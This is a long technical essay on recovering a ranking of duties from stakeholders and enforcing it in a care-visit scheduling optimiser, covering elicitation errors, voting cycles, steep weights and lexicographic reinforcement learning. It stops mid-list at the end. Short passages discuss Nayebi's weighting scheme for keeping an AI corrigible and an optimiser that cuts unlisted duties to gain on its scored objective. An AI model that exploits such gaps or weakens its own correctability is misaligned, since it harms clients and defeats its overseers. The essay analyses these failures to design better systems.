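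Models of real people's sessions disagreed on 20.4 per cent of pairs. If real people's rules were as easy to learn as the simulated one, limited data would account for 11.4 of those percentage points, or 56 per cent of the disagreement, leaving 9 points. With logistic regression instead of random forests, limited data would account for 62 per cent, leaving 6.6 points.

Boerstler and colleagues take the 9-point gap between real and simulated people as evidence that participants change how they decide from one session to the next. Some probably do, but the gap is likely to overstate how much. The simulated rule is unusually easy to learn, because waiting time alone decides three-quarters of random pairs. The model would probably make more errors on someone who steadily weighed all five features. Occasional slips would also make the models of a person's sessions disagree more, even if her rule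 never changed. A fairer comparison would simulate each participant with her own fitted weights and rate of slips.

The table also seems to show that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. But the models compared between people were built from all of each person's sessions, while those compared within a person were built from one session each. Single-session models are noisier, so using them for both comparisons would probably show less agreement between people and a wider gap.

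The larger study, by Keswani and colleagues, offers better evidence of real change. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Limited data would lower agreement equally for all pairs, so it can't explain this trend. However, the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, and the study lasted days rather than months.

About half of the 404 participants had relatively stable answers, and over the sessions these people came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these participants were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The difference matters for a ranking because someone who increasingly decides by one feature will look more like a strict ranker. An agency that questions a coordinator over several days could therefore find a strict priority that the questioning helped to produce.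 It can fit her early and late answers separately, show her both results and ask which she stands by.

### What unstable answers do to a recovered ranking

A 14 per cent error rate is more serious for a ranking than for a single question, because a ranking depends on many answers. Suppose a coordinator has a settled ranking of five duties, and the analyst tries to recover it with the seven-question sort. If each answer has an independent 14 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.86⁷, or about 0.35. The agency would probably get the wrong ranking without knowing it, since the sort can't detect mistakes.

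Asking each question three times and taking the majority helps. A majority of three is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.947.

The chance that all seven majorities are right is 0.947⁷, or about 0.68.

| Answers per question | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that all seven are right | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 7 |
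| 3 | 0.947 | 0.68 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.978 | 0.86 | 35 |

The analyst can save some of this effort by asking a question a third time only if the first two answers differ. The result is the same, and the average number of answers falls from 21 to about 16.

The calculation assumes that everyone errs equally often, which isn't true. Suppose half of the coordinators never err and the other half err 28 per cent of the time, which keeps the average at 14 per cent. A single round then recovers the whole ranking for everyone in the first group but for only 10 per cent of the second, and asking three times raises that to only 23 per cent. If a coordinator's answers are nearly random, no practical number of repeats will help. The analyst should therefore estimate each coordinator's error rate, and leave the order of two duties open if the coordinator keeps changing her answer about them.

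Repeated answers also need to be as independent as possible. If the analyst asks the same question three times in ten minutes, the coordinator may repeat her first answer from memory. It is better to spread the repeats over several days and change the layout and the client's name. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names in their dilemmas for this reason.

The 14 per cent figure may also be wrong for coordinators. It comes from members of the public with nothing at stake, answering questions chosen to divide people. Professionals who make such choices every day may be more consistent, though neither kidney study tested this. Their mistakes may also do less damage if they mostly involve duties adjacent in the ranking, since each mistake would then swap only those two duties.

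### When majorities rank the duties in a circle

The same error rate can make people who agree appear to disagree. Two coordinators with identical rankings who each err 14 per cent of the time will give different answers to about a quarter of the questions. Similarly, the typical annotator in the driving study matched the overall preference only about 84 per cent of the time. An agency should therefore check how consistently each stakeholder answers the same question before it concludes that stakeholders disagree with each other.

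Sometimes the disagreement is real. Suppose a coordinator, a client and a carer each have a consistent ranking:

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Safety | Consent | Punctuality |
| Client | Consent | Punctuality | Safety |
| Carer | Punctuality | Safety | Consent |

The coordinator and the carer put safety above consent, the coordinator and the client put consent above punctuality, and the client and the carer put punctuality above safety. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Thresholds can produce a cycle within one person's choices, but here nobody's own ranking contains one.

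The Marquis de Condorcet, a pioneer of social choice theory, discovered this problem in the eighteenth century. The field studies, among other things, how a group can form coherent preferences from those of its members (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

An agency could easily miss the circle. If the three stakeholders vote on safety against consent and then on consent against punctuality, the results suggest the order safety, consent, punctuality, and a third vote seems unnecessary. If they had instead voted on consent against punctuality and then on punctuality against safety, consent would have come first, so whoever chooses the order of the votes also chooses the top duty.

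Circles are uncommon with three duties. Three people's rankings can combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a circle, so the chance would be 1 in 18 if the rankings were random. Five duties contain ten sets of three, each with the same chance, so the expected number of circles would be 10/18, or about 0.56. Real stakeholders' rankings probably agree more than random ones, which should make circles rarer.

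Changing the voting method doesn't remove the difficulty. A points system would tie the three duties in this example, because each has one first, one second and one third place. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, no single person controls the outcome, and the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* says that no single method is best in all situations. An agency therefore has to decide which drawbacks it can accept.

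### Pooling the answers

The simplest approach is to fit one model to everybody's answers. This gives the planner a single ranking, each person needs to answer only a few questions, and random errors tend to cancel out. Freedman and colleagues did this with 8,092 choices between kidney patients. They gave each of the eight patient profiles a score *p* so that the probability of people preferring profile *i* to profile *j* is close to *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

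The gap between the top profile's score of 1 and the next profile's 0.24 shows only how rarely people chose the second patient over the first, not that saving the first matters four times as much. Freedman and colleagues therefore also tried evenly spaced scores in the same order, and in their simulations patients were matched in almost the same proportions with either set. This is reassuring for an agency that has recovered little more than an order. However, the scores only broke ties between solutions with equally many transplants, so their size might matter more in a system that traded them against the number of transplants.

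Pooling everyone's answers into one model can predict choices almost as well as fitting a separate model to each person. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using two datasets from repeated kidney surveys and three types of model. The separate models were more accurate in five of the six comparisons, by at most 2 percentage points, and the pooled model was more accurate in the sixth. The small gap is weak support for pooling, because many of the randomly drawn pairs are easy and most people would answer them alike. The pooled models also used details such as each participant's location, so their predictions could partly reflect differences between people.

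The main objection to pooling is that it can ignore a minority's ranking. If 60 per cent of stakeholders put safety first and 40 per cent put consent first, the pooled ranking puts safety first in every case, and the clients in the minority never get their way. With few stakeholders, a vote can also misidentify the majority view. Suppose two coordinators put safety above consent and a third disagrees. If each answers wrongly 14 per cent of the time, a single vote among the three gives the wrong result 23 per cent of the time.

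### Keeping several rankings

An agency can fit a separate ranking to each person or group. This works well when a choice mainly affects one person. If a client would rather have a late visit from a carer she likes than a punctual one from a stranger, the planner can follow her ranking for her visits and another client's ranking for his. It works less well when clients share resources. If two clients need the same carer at nine o'clock, the planner needs a rule for choosing between them, which their separate rankings don't provide.

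*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* handles shared resources by drawing rankings at random. It uses the same survey answers as Freedman and colleagues, but estimates how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population instead of fitting one set of scores. Each time a new patient and donor enter the simulated exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to prioritise the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The program therefore sometimes uses rare views, but less often than common ones. As before, the weights only break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants.

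The paper evaluates the method by the average position of the patients who received a kidney in the rankings drawn for their donors, where 1 is the best of the eight profiles. Over 50 simulated runs of five years, the medians were:

| Method | Median average position |
|---|---|
| Rankings drawn at random from the population | 3.24 |
| One pooled set of scores | 3.66 |
| No priorities | 4.06 |

All three methods matched about 62 per cent of patients. Under the pooled scores, patients with the most popular profile were almost always matched with a kidney, whereas the random draws spread the kidneys more evenly.

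The improvement from 3.66 to 3.24 is unsurprising, because it is measured against the same drawn rankings that the new method is designed to satisfy, and the pooled method doesn't use those rankings. A more independent test would be to show the resulting allocations to new participants and ask which they prefer. The original participants also did not represent the public.

A serious drawback of drawing the planner's ranking at random is that a client could get an unsafe visit. If nine in ten stakeholders put safety first, one draw in ten would still put another duty first. Occasional exceptions may be fair when allocating a scarce benefit, but they defeat the purpose of a strict priority. The planner might also treat two clients in the same situation differently, and the agency would have to explain that the difference was due to chance.

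### Keeping only what people agree on

A third option is to build in only the priorities that all the stakeholders share, and leave the rest open. For example, if they all rank safety above punctuality but disagree about where consent belongs, the planner can treat safety's priority over punctuality as settled and refer any case that depends on consent's rank to a coordinator. This is like the cautious inference that handles one person's missing answers, except that the rankings come from different people. Shared priorities can't form a circle, because any circle would also appear in each person's own ranking. The planner also never imposes a priority that a stakeholder rejected.

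Unanimity may leave very little, though. The three stakeholders whose majorities form a circle don't agree on a single pair, and in a large group one dissenter can block any priority. The agency could settle for a large majority, and a short argument shows how large it must be to rule out circles:

1. Suppose majorities rank *k* duties in a circle. The circle has *k* steps, each saying that one duty outranks the next.
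2. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most *k* − 1 of the steps, because agreeing with all of them would make her own ranking a circle.
3. The average support for a step is therefore at most (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people, and at least one step has no more than the average.

With three duties, accepting only the priorities that more than two-thirds of the people share prevents those priorities from forming a circle. With five duties, the share has to exceed four-fifths. Even then, the planner can override a minority of nearly a fifth, so the agency should check who is in that minority. If most of the dissenters are clients and the disputed duty is consent, the size of the majority is a poor reason to overrule them.

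### Letting the stakeholders talk

Deliberation means bringing the stakeholders together to explain their rankings and then asking them again. Its main advantage is that it can clear up disagreements that rest on misunderstandings. A coordinator might rank punctuality low until a client explains that she can't get out of bed until the carer arrives. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several studies in which people sometimes changed a moral belief after hearing a compelling argument against it. An agency has more reason to accept changes like these than unexplained changes between Monday and Thursday.

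Deliberation can also produce agreement for bad reasons. Clients depend on the agency for their care and may be reluctant to contradict its staff, and carers may defer to the coordinators who assign their shifts. To limit this, each person can answer the conflict questions alone before the meeting and again a few weeks afterwards. If a client adopts the coordinator's ranking during the meeting but has returned to her own when she answers again, the agency shouldn't count her as having agreed.

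## Building the ranking into an optimiser

Suppose the agency has settled on safety first, then consent, then punctuality. The planner must now follow that order while completing as many visits as possible. Developers have three main ways to make it do this.

Designers can have the planner optimise in sequence. It finds the best safety score any plan achieves and discards every plan that scores lower. It then does the same for consent, then for punctuality, and picks the plan with the most visits from those left. Designers can instead impose limits by setting a minimum score for each duty and having the planner maximise visits among the plans that meet every minimum. Or they can use steep weights, combining the duties and the visits into one total in which each duty counts enough to outweigh everything ranked below it.

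The three methods can pick three different plans from the same list:

| Plan | Safety, consent, punctuality | Visits | Optimising in sequence | Limits of 2 on each duty | Weights 16, 4 and 1, plus a point per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | (3, 3, 2) | 38 | **Chosen** | Allowed | 100 |
| H | (3, 2, 3) | 42 | Dropped on consent | Allowed | **101, chosen** |
| J | (2, 3, 3) | 44 | Dropped on safety | **Chosen** | 91 |
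| K | (1, 0, 3) | 60 | Dropped on safety | Not allowed | 79 |

Only optimising in sequence follows the ranking here. Under the limits, raising the safety score above 2 adds no benefit, so the planner accepts a less safe plan to get more visits. The weights favour plan H because its four extra visits and extra point of punctuality outweigh a point of consent.

Limits suit a duty with a recognised minimum, such as a rule that two carers must operate a hoist. But the agency has to know what is achievable before it sets limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) points out that a designer may want a system to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe that is. On a day when half the carers are ill, it may be impossible to meet every limit, and the limits don't show which duty should give way. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues,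 2025) makes this criticism of methods that treat safety limits as an unordered set.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes a way to give limits an order. The program first checks whether any solution meets the top limit, then adds the next limit, and continues until no solution meets them all. The agency would then know how far down the list it can keep its promises that day.

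Optimising in sequence also uses limits, but the planner calculates them. Once it has found the best safety score, it sets that score as a limit and optimises consent. This takes four optimisations, one for each of the three duties and one for the visits, which is little computation for a daily timetable. Steep weights are attractive mainly because most optimisation software maximises a single number.

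### How steep the weights must be

The weights must meet the same inequality as in the hardest conflict questions, but it now has to include the task objective and cover every plan that the optimiser could find. Let *g*ᵢ be the smallest nonzero difference possible on duty *i*, and *R*ⱼ the largest difference possible on each item *j* below it. If duty *i* is the first on which two plans differ, it puts the better plan ahead by at least *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, and the lower items can reduce that lead by at most the sum of *w*ⱼ*R*ⱼ. The weighted total therefore follows the ranking if, for every duty *i*,

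*w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ > Σ *w*ⱼ*R*ⱼ, summed over every item *j* below *i*.

If each duty is scored from 0 to 3, weights of 16 for safety, 4 for consent and 1 for punctuality preserve the ranking. They no longer do so if the agency extends the consent scale to 5, because a 5-point difference in consent then adds 20 to the total, while one point of safety adds only 16. Adding 1 to the total for each visit also breaks the ranking, since 17 extra visits outweigh a point of safety, five outweigh a point of consent, and two outweigh a point of punctuality.

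If no plan can contain more than 60 visits, the agency can multiply the three weights by 61, giving 976, 244 and 61. A point of punctuality then outweighs any possible gain in visits, and the planner picks plan G.

If the number of visits has no upper limit, no finite weights are enough to enforce the ranking, because a large enough gain in visits can always outweigh a loss of safety. This could happen if the planner took over a whole region and could gain 1,000 visits by giving up one point of safety. The planner might also inflate the count by splitting one long visit into ten short ones.

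The remedy is to limit how much the task objective can add to a plan's score. The agency can stop counting visits above some number, or replace the number of visits *v* with *v*/(*v* + 40), which rises with every extra visit but never reaches 1. Added to the original weights of 16, 4 and 1, this fraction can only break ties between plans that score the same on every duty. But it also biases the planner against uncertain visits. The planner would choose a certain 40 visits, which scores 0.5, over an even chance of 0 or 100, which scores 0.36 on average, although the gamble yields 50 visits on average.

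Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses steep weights to keep an AI system corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown by people. The system gets five scores, in descending priority, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful at its task. Usefulness must stay between −*B* and *B*. A lie lowers the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, while the score for irreversible effects can change by at most 1 and usefulness by at most 2*B*. With weights α₃, α₄ and α₅ on the last three scores, Nayebi's condition for truthfulness amounts to

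2α₃ > α₄ + 2*B*α₅,

which is the same inequality as the planner's. The larger *B* is, the steeper the weights must be, and without a bound the proof fails.

Steep weights also become impractical when there are many duties on fine scales. With eight duties scored from 0 to 100, each weight has to be 101 times the one below, and the totals reach about 10¹⁶. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent every whole number of that size, so rounding may erase differences in the lowest duty's score.

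A developer should check the inequality even if a formula is called lexicographic. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a program to produce scientific ideas and scores each one on five primary and four secondary items. As printed, its "lexicographic" reward counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while one that meets all five primary items scores 5. Giving five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would have put the primary items first.

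### Relaxing ranked rules in turn

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have combined limits with a ranking. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, sort the rules of a rulebook into classes and rank the classes. Their program first looks for a route that meets every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again, working upwards through the combinations. If each of the planner's duties were a rule to be fully met, it would try relaxing them in this order:

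1. nothing
2. punctuality
3. consent
4. consent and punctuality
5. safety
6. safety and punctuality
7. safety and consent
8. all three

When the program relaxes a rule, it still penalises any breach by adding the size of the breach to the objective it minimises, with larger weights for higher classes. It also reports which rules it actually broke, which would help an agency explain to a client why a visit was late. The number of combinations of enforced and relaxed classes doubles with each added class, so seven classes could need up to 128 attempts.

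As printed, the procedure can break a higher rule more often than necessary to protect a lower one, because it stops at the first combination that works. Suppose no plan can respect every refusal. At step 3 the planner keeps every visit punctual and finds a plan that ignores two refusals. If it had gone on to step 4, it might have found one that ignores only one refusal and makes one client wait. The step 4 plan is better under Xiao and colleagues' definition of a better route. A simple repair is to relax all the lower classes whenever a higher one has to be relaxed, then minimise breaches class by class, starting with the highest. Three duties would then need at most four attempts.

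An advantage of this approach is that two routes tie on a rule if both meet it fully, even if one meets it by a wider margin. The program can then compare them on lower rules and the task. If both routes break the rule, it compares the sizes of the breaches. Xiao and colleagues say that continuous scores are very unlikely to be equal, so they don't consider ties between whole routes.

### Why the optimiser needs slack

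Exact ties are common on a scale from 0 to 3 but almost never occur on a continuous one. Suppose the agency replaces the safety score with the estimated probability that someone falls during the day. One plan has a risk of 3.10 per cent and another 3.11 per cent. Optimising in sequence keeps only the first, even if it ignores five refusals and the second ignores none. If 1,000 candidate plans all have slightly different risks, only one is left after the first step, so consent, punctuality and visits never affect the choice.

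Slack, the loss on a higher duty that the optimiser may accept before it turns to lower ones, prevents this. If the plans' risks are spread evenly between 2 and 12 per cent, a slack of half a percentage point keeps about 50 of the 1,000 plans. The planner then compares those on consent, again with some slack, and so on down to visits.

The coordinator's own threshold for safety is a natural starting point for the slack, since it seems reasonable to accept a difference she wouldn't notice or care about in order to respect a refusal. But she may overlook a small difference now and then, in either direction, while the planner will give up nearly all the permitted safety whenever that helps it meet a lower-ranked duty. Raising the chance of a fall by half a percentage point every day could mean nearly two more days a year on which someone falls.

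Slack can also make the choice depend on a plan that the planner doesn't pick. Suppose the slack is half a percentage point, and the planner compares these plans:

| Plan | Risk of a fall | Consent score |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2.0% | 2 |
| M | 2.4% | 3 |
| N | 1.8% | 0 |

If only L and M are available, both survive the first step, and M wins on consent. Adding N lowers the cut-off from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent, so M drops out, and L beats N on consent. Adding a plan that is not chosen therefore changes which carer the client gets. Setting a fixed level of risk that counts as safe enough would avoid this, but the agency would again have to know what is achievable. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a traveller who could either accept a journey up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible, which is slack, or require arrival within 30 minutes, which is a fixed level.

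### Learning a policy that keeps the order

So far the planner has picked one plan a day from a list. If it reschedules during the day, as carers fall ill and clients change their minds, each decision affects the options that remain later. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem because the program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

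Skalse and colleagues adapt reinforcement learning to ranked rewards in two ways. Their value-based method filters actions. For each reward, the program estimates the value of each action, which is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from then on. To choose an action, it takes these steps:

1. Find the best value for the top reward, and keep every action within a small tolerance of it.
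2. Among those, find the best value for the second reward, and keep every action within the tolerance of that.
3. Continue down the list, and pick at random from whatever is left.

Suppose three ways of reassigning a visit have safety values of 5.00, 4.98 and 4.20, and consent values of 1, 3 and 9. With a tolerance of 0.05 on safety, the program keeps the first two and picks the second, which has the higher consent value. The program rules out the third on safety, so its consent value of 9 makes no difference.

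The program must also apply this filter when it updates its estimates. In one version, it estimates the consent value of an action by assuming that it will later take only actions that pass the safety filter. Otherwise it might overestimate the consent value by assuming that it would take unsafe shortcuts later.

Their policy-based method is for problems with too many situations to list. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The program adjusts the parameters quickly to improve the top reward, and slowly enough to improve the second that the top reward has almost settled before the second changes much. A penalty protects the top reward. It grows while that reward is more than a small tolerance below the level it had reached, and shrinks once the reward recovers. In effect, each update maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, and the program itself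 adjusts the weights.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Skalse and colleagues prove that the value-based method eventually learns a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The numbers of situations and actions must be finite, and the rewards must be bounded. Either the discount factors must be below 1 or every run must end. The program must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and its updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The tolerance must be above zero but smaller than the gap in value between any two actions, for every situation and every reward.

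Skalse and colleagues call the condition on the tolerance quite strong, because nobody can generally know those gaps in advance. As printed, the condition is even stronger. If any two actions tie exactly, the smallest gap is zero and no tolerance qualifies. If no two actions tie, a tolerance below the smallest gap leaves only one action after the first filter, so the lower rewards never matter. They probably mean the smallest nonzero gap. The theorem then covers problems with exact ties, but a program still can't know the gaps before it has learned the values. Skalse and colleagues expect a tolerance that shrinks slowly enough to work in practice, but they don't prove it.

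They also give a guarantee that holds for any tolerance. In the long run, the policy's total top reward falls short of the best possible by at most

tolerance / (1 − discount factor).

The program can lose up to the tolerance at every step, and the discounted losses add up to tolerance × (1 + γ + γ² + …), where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted loss is 1. If the top reward is −1 for each injury, this equals one certain, immediate injury. An agency should therefore decide on the total loss it can accept and calculate the tolerance from that. To keep the total within 0.05 at the same discount factor, the tolerance can be at most 0.0005.

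The same bound holds for the second reward, but Skalse and colleagues show that it can't be extended to the third or lower without further assumptions. A tolerance on safety allows actions that a strict ranking would exclude. The program may choose one of these because it does better on consent, and nothing limits how badly that action does on punctuality or visits.

The policy-based method has a different guarantee. If the ordinary learning method underneath it reliably finds a good policy for one reward, the ranked version finds a correspondingly good policy for several ranked rewards. As with gradient descent, no small change would improve that policy, but it may not be the best one. Neither method guarantees safe behaviour during training, so an agency would have to train the planner in a simulation.

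### How ranked learning performed in tests

Skalse and colleagues found that training time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 situations. They then compared their methods with three that maximise a reward subject to a limit, running each method ten times in three simulated environments. Their methods ranked minimising a safety cost above maximising the task reward.

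In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay within a safe region, the value-based method earned the most reward of the methods that learned to be safe. The two policy-based versions were safer but earned less. On a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the program one time in ten, the value-based method was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based versions earned the most reward there and were about as safe as two of their rivals.

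The lack of reward on the grid may come from the problem with ties. The random pushes probably give nearly every square a slightly different risk, so the safest move seldom ties with a move towards the goal. Skalse and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the method may instead have learned badly.

In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy junction. Every method caused about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the program improves on its second objective when the first is too hard. This seems the wrong way to fail when a duty has strict priority. A planner that can't learn to keep clients safe should stop and call a coordinator rather than get better at fitting in visits, and the agency would have to build in that behaviour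 separately.

### Where thresholds fail

An older method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, caps each action's value at a level that counts as good enough. Actions at or above the cap tie, and the next objective decides between them. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) formally defines the method. Tercan and Prabhu describe two kinds of problem in which this form of slack fails.

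The first kind, which they credit to earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, involves a capped total that builds up along the way. The program compares only future additions with the cap and ignores what has already built up. Suppose clients may wait for a total of 30 minutes a day and have already waited 25 by noon. The program would still treat any afternoon with up to 30 minutes of waiting as acceptable, so the day's total could reach 55 minutes.

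The second kind is a task in which the program must reach a goal and, secondarily, avoid bad squares on the way. Say the goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the cap is 10. The last move before the goal has a value of 10, the move before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. Only the last move reaches the cap, so the program takes the shortest route, even across bad squares. Without discounting, every move has a value of 10, because the program could still reach the goal afterwards. All moves then tie, so the program may never reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu report that using slack instead of a cap also fails in this task if the slack is the same everywhere.

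Their alternative changes the policy directly. For each objective, the program works out the gradient, the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. If a step along the lower objective's gradient would make a higher objective worse, the program uses the nearest direction that would not. Suppose the policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the top objective and (−1, 1) for the lower one. A step along (−1, 1) would make the top objective worse, so the program moves along (0, 1) instead.

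A step in a direction that looks neutral for the higher objectives can still make them worse because the step has some length, just as any step from the top of a round hill leads down. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add a safety margin that steers each step slightly towards improving the higher objectives. In the two maze tasks where the older method fails, 7 of 10 training runs on one and 4 of 10 on the other produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. The method can solve these tasks, but an agency that trained its planner only once might well end up with a bad one.

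### Newer methods

Qiu and colleagues also adjust gradients, but at each training step they randomly choose how many of the top objectives to focus on. Without this, a program can spend its early training near an easy low-priority goal and hardly explore the situations relevant to higher-priority ones. They trained a simulated agent to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and then visit two goals in order of priority. After a million training steps, their method completed every subtask on all three versions of the map, while Tercan and Prabhu's method and a policy-based method by Skalse and colleagues each failed to complete some. When Qiu and colleagues reversed the priority of the goals, the agent went round the obstacle the other way.

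Qiu and colleagues designed these small tests themselves, so the results are weak evidence that the method would outperform other methods elsewhere. Even in the simplest version, the agent averaged 98 on its top objective, staying on the map, slightly below a perfect score. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to leftover random exploration. An agency should switch this exploration off before using the planner, because a strict priority in training doesn't prevent random breaches.

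Other recent work applies the same ideas in different settings:

- *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans routes when the probabilities are already known. At each layer, it keeps the actions within a small slack of the best. Its top objective can be the worst single cost on a route, while lower ones add up costs. For the planner, that could mean limiting the day's most dangerous lift first and total lateness afterwards.
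- *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) chooses actions that minimise the expected number of norm violations first and puts the task reward last. In one variant, reaching the goal is a separate objective above the task reward.
- *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler type of problem, in which a program learns from repeated single choices. It bounds the regret on each objective, meaning the reward lost while learning.

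### Strict priority under risk

An action usually has only some chance of breaching a duty, and strict priority has drastic consequences when it applies to chances.

Standard utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop this assumption for a single unsafe outcome. Their "Safety First" axiom makes any gamble with a positive chance of that outcome worse than every gamble without it. They build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that someone who gives up continuity but keeps the other standard axioms still maximises expected utility, except that her utilities are lists of numbers that she compares lexicographically. With one unsafe outcome, the list has two numbers, so she first compares the chances of staying safe and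 considers expected reward only if they tie.

The planner would therefore put any reduction in the chance of a breach ahead of everything else. It would cancel 40 visits to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of a crash, provided that cancelling carried no risk of its own. If the harm done by missed visits were also scored, the planner would send the carers out again, but it would still accept any delay and ignore any refusal if doing so cut the total risk by another billionth. If the probabilities are continuous, exact ties almost never occur, so the task objective again has no influence.

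A cut-off avoids this. The agency could treat risks of up to 0.1 per cent per visit as if they were zero, and let consent, punctuality and the number of visits decide between plans that meet that standard. But small risks add up. If 1,000 visits each carry an independent risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The planner would have approved every visit, although together they made a breach more likely than not.

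Jackson and Smith turned this into an objection to absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Killing him is permissible if he is attacking those people but absolutely forbidden if he is innocent, and nobody can be sure which he is. Suppose the rule allows the shot if the chance of his innocence is at most 5 per cent. Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group and each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Either shot is permissible by itself. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. It is hard to see how two permissible acts could together be forbidden when neither changes the reasons for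 the other.

Huemer generalised the objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) to any theory that gives one kind of reason strict priority over another. If the priority applies only when a breach is certain, it hardly ever matters, because almost nothing is certain. If it applies to every risk, however small, it is absurdly demanding. If it applies only above some cut-off, it leads to the puzzle of the two skiers.

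In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that the chances shouldn't be combined across people. They think each shot has to be justified only to the person it might wrong. A skier can object if he is too likely to be innocent, but nobody can object to the chance that at least one of the skiers is. If this is right, the agency may impose a risk of 0.1 per cent on each of 1,000 clients, even though it will probably harm at least one of them. People already think about buses and vaccines in a similar way. But the reply doesn't help if all 1,000 risks fall on the same client. Someone with a visit every day has 1,000 visits in under three years, and she can reasonably object to the resulting 63 per cent chance of harm.

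Another response is to apply the cut-off to a whole course of action. The agency could allow each client a total risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 visits, or about 1 in 100,000 per visit if divided equally. The planner would have to keep a running total, and it might reject a visit in December that it would have approved in January. Defenders of absolute rules may find that awkward, since the two visits are alike in every other respect. It seems acceptable for an agency, which would only be keeping to a risk budget. It is harder to decide what to do when the budget runs out and the client still needs care.

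A third solution is to use steep weights. Weights of 16, 4 and 1 still put safety first when the outcomes are certain. But a 10 per cent chance of losing one point of safety lowers the expected score by only 1.6, so the planner would accept that risk in exchange for a guaranteed point of consent, worth 4. This avoids both the problem of the billionth of a risk and the puzzle of the two skiers, because risks count in proportion to their size and add up across visits. Anyone who believes that safety has strict priority over every other consideration, even under risk, will object that using steep weights abandons that principle.

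The agency also can't infer the right weights from choices between plans whose outcomes are certain. Weights of 1,000, 30 and 1 rank all 64 combinations of scores in the same order as weights of 16, 4 and 1. But with weights of 16, 4 and 1, the planner risks a point of safety to gain a point of consent whenever the chance of losing the safety point is below 25 per cent, while with weights of 1,000, 30 and 1 that chance has to be below 3 per cent. To choose between the two sets of weights, the agency has to ask the coordinator about risks, for example whether she would respect a refusal if it meant a 10 per cent chance that the visit is one point less safe.

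## Checking whether the optimised system keeps to the ranking

A planner can follow a correctly recovered ranking exactly and still choose timetables that the coordinator would reject. The ranking orders only the duties on the list, and the planner represents those duties only by their scores. The coordinator answered questions about only a few of the plans that an optimiser might find. Each of these gaps causes a different kind of failure with its own warning sign.

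### Duties missing from the list

Suppose nobody listed the duty not to rush clients through their care. Carers have always spent a few unhurried minutes on each visit. Moving those minutes into travel time makes the next visit more punctual, so the planner cuts every visit to the minimum length in the contract. Safety and consent scores stay the same and punctuality improves, so the new timetable ranks higher. Once every visit is on time, the planner uses any spare minutes to fit in extra visits. An unlisted duty therefore ranks below even the task objective.

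Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. Their model makes four assumptions:

- A state of the world, *s*, has *L* attributes that a person cares about. Her utility, the overall value of the state to her, is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for shared resources. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always makes room to raise another.
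- Each attribute has a minimum.
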